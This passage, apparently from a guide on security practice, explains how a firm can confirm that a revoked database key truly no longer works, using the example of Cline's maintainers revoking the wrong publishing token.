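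The last step is to check that the old key no longer works, even if the administration page lists it as revoked. Cline's maintainers believed they had revoked their publishing token, but they had deleted the wrong one. Before revoking the key, the firm should use it to send a harmless lookup straight to the database, from an address the database accepts, and confirm that the lookup succeeds. After revoking the key, it should send the same lookup from the same machine. If the database now rejects the key, the revocation worked. An error about the network address wouldn't prove that, because the key might still work from somewhere else.
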